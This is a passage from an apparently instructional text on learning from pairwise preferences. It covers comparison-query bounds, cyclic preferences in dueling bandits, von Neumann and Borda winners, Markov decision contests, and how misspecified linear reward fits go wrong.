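With more features, the bad case requires extreme precision. Every extra policy in the table adds two decimal places to the third feature. Kane and colleagues prove that if $B$ bits are enough to write down each point, about $B\log n$ questions reveal all the labels. They rank a sample of points and take the differences between neighbours in the ranking. There are $2^m$ ways to add up some of $m$ differences, but vectors with short descriptions have far fewer possible sums when $m$ is large enough, so two different selections must give the same total. One point's position relative to the end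 of the ranking can therefore be deduced from comparisons among the others. If we start from the top of the ranking, we can use the same argument to rule out a policy as the best without asking about it.

Kane and colleagues define the inference dimension as the sample size at which such a deduction is always possible. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) notes that this is a worst-case measure. It uses an average-case version to show that large random samples can need few questions even when the inference dimension is infinite. A designer whose list contains ordinary policies with features rounded to a few digits may therefore do well without mixtures.

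### When no policy beats all the others

A dueling bandit that compares single runs can fail to find a best policy even when reward is linear and the person makes no mistakes. As in the airport example, a policy can win most single-run comparisons and still be worse on average. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* proves that three policies can even beat one another in a cycle, as the following three do.

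| Policy | Return | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | Always 3 | 3.0 |
| Y | 4 with probability 0.6, otherwise 1 | 2.8 |
| Z | 5 with probability 0.4, otherwise 2 | 3.2 |

Y beats X 60% of the time, X beats Z 60% of the time, and Z beats Y 64% of the time, so there is no Condorcet winner, although Z has the highest value.

Noise in the person's answers can remove the cycle. If the person follows the Bradley–Terry model with a weight of 1 on the return, Z beats X 51% of the time and Y 55% of the time, so Z is the Condorcet winner. With a weight of 2, the cycle comes back. Whether the dueling bandit works therefore depends on how decisive the person is. A learner that fits the weight to the returns of the runs shown selects Z in both cases.

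*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* rules out cycles by assuming that a better policy beats a worse one by a margin of at least a constant times their difference in value. The best policy is then the Condorcet winner. The assumption holds, for instance, if the probability of preferring one trajectory to another increases linearly with the difference in their rewards.

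Under this assumption, the learner can compare actions within each state instead of treating whole policies as arms. It works backwards from the last step, running a small dueling bandit over the actions in each state and following the actions already chosen for later steps. If preferences are also strongly transitive and a simulator can start from any state, this takes on the order of $H^2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, up to a logarithmic factor. For example, ten states with four actions each give only 40 state-action pairs, compared with over a million deterministic policies.

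If there is no Condorcet winner, the learner needs another definition of the best policy. Dudík and colleagues propose the von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that beats or ties every other policy. One always exists, because it is an optimal strategy in a game where two players each choose a policy and the player whose policy is preferred wins. For X, Y and Z, the von Neumann winner chooses X about 41% of the time and each of the others about 29% of the time. This mixture ties with all three policies, but its average return is 3.0. If the person cares about average return, they lose 0.2 per run by following the mixture instead of Z.

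Another choice is the Borda winner, the arm with the highest chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. In the example this is Z. A Borda winner also always exists, but adding weak policies that one arm beats more often than another does can change which arm wins. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026) uses Borda scores when the pair of options shown also affects what happens next, as when a recommendation changes what a user wants to see. With known transitions, the lowest achievable regret grows like $T^{2/3}$. It is $H^{1/3}$ times what it would be if the pairs had no such effect, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, so the regret doubles when an episode has eight steps.

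### Markov decision contests

The cycle above came from the randomness of single runs, but people can also have cyclic preferences between outcomes that involve no randomness. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, give two common causes. One is preferring whichever option is better on two out of three features. The other is majority voting in a group, which can produce a cycle even if every member has consistent preferences.

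A Markov decision contest is an MDP with a preference margin in place of the reward. For two state-action pairs $z$ and $z'$, the margin $M(z,z')$ is positive if the person prefers $z$, and $M(z,z') = -M(z',z)$. To compare two policies, we draw a state-action pair from the long-run behaviour of each and average the margin over such draws. A policy is optimal if this average is at least zero against every other policy, which makes the policy a kind of von Neumann winner.

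An ordinary reward is the special case $M(z,z') = r(z) - r(z')$. This form requires margins to add up, so that

$$M(z,z'') = M(z,z') + M(z',z'').$$

A cycle violates this condition, since three positive margins can't add up to zero.

Colaço Carr and colleagues assume that every policy settles into a single long-run pattern, and prove that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, although it may have to randomise. They also show how to find an optimal policy with a linear program that has $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A| + |\mathcal S| + 1$ variables. For ten states and four actions, the program has 51 variables, while the standard way to solve such a game would list over a million deterministic policies. For larger problems, they propose an iterative method whose error shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ iterations, and they tested a neural-network version on 13 tasks.

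Planning with cyclic preferences is therefore about as easy as planning with rewards, but the contest requires known margins. Learning them is harder, because forty state-action pairs have 780 margins between them, while a linear reward has only a handful of weights. The person must also judge single steps rather than whole trajectories.

### What a linear fit returns when the model is wrong

A linear method always returns some policy, even if no weights can explain the person's answers. Suppose three policies have value vectors $P = (3,1,2)$, $Q = (2,3,1)$ and $R = (1,2,3)$, and 90% of the time the person picks whichever of two policies is better on two of the three features. They then usually pick P over Q, Q over R, and R over P.

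If the learner queries each pair 100 times, the maximum-likelihood weights are equal for all three features, because the three query directions add up to zero and the answers' effects on the weights cancel. The fitted model therefore rates the policies as equally good and predicts a 50% split on every query, when the actual split is 90 to 10. More answers in the same proportions only reduce the uncertainty around this estimate.

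If the learner asks about P and Q 200 times and about each of the other pairs 100 times, the fitted values are about 0.33 for P, 0 for R and −0.33 for Q. The learner then returns P, although the person prefers R to P 90% of the time. If it had asked most often about Q and R instead, it would have returned Q. An adaptive learner chooses how often to ask about each pair, so its choice of questions can determine which policy it returns.

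A learner that assumes exact answers may miss a contradiction in the person's preferences. Once the person has preferred P to Q and Q to R, every remaining set of weights makes P better than R. The learner therefore returns P with apparent certainty and never asks about P and R, though that question would have revealed the contradiction. With noisy answers, a designer can compare the fitted probability for each pair with the observed share, since a predicted 50% against an observed 90% after 100 answers can't be chance.

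A missing feature causes a different error. Suppose that in the four-policy example C uses a toll road, which the features don't record. For the person with weights $(3,2)$, the toll lowers C's value from 30 to 25, so A, at 28, is the best policy. The value-ratio method compares A, B and mixtures of them with "do nothing", none of which involves a toll. It correctly finds that B is worth 22/28 as much as A, calculates that C is worth 30, and returns C. The person loses 3 units, and measuring the ratio more precisely wouldn't help. A dueling bandit would avoid the mistake, because the person would take the toll into account when comparing A with C.

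Including C in the queries corrects the choice but can distort the weights. For a person a tenth as decisive, A, B and C are worth 2.8, 2.2 and 2.5. With enough answers about these three pairs, the fitted weights approach $(0.05, -0.05)$. These weights fit all three comparisons perfectly and rank A first, but the negative second weight implies that the person dislikes scenery. If a designer later adds a toll-free policy at $(8,4)$, which saves as much time as A and has better scenery, the learner ranks it below A, even though it is worth 3.2 and A is worth 2.8.

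The weights match every answer so far, so checking the fit would not reveal this error, but comparing the new policy directly with A would. When there are many candidate policies, a learner can use the linear model to find a few promising ones and then ask the person to compare those directly. This adds only a few questions when the answers are exact.
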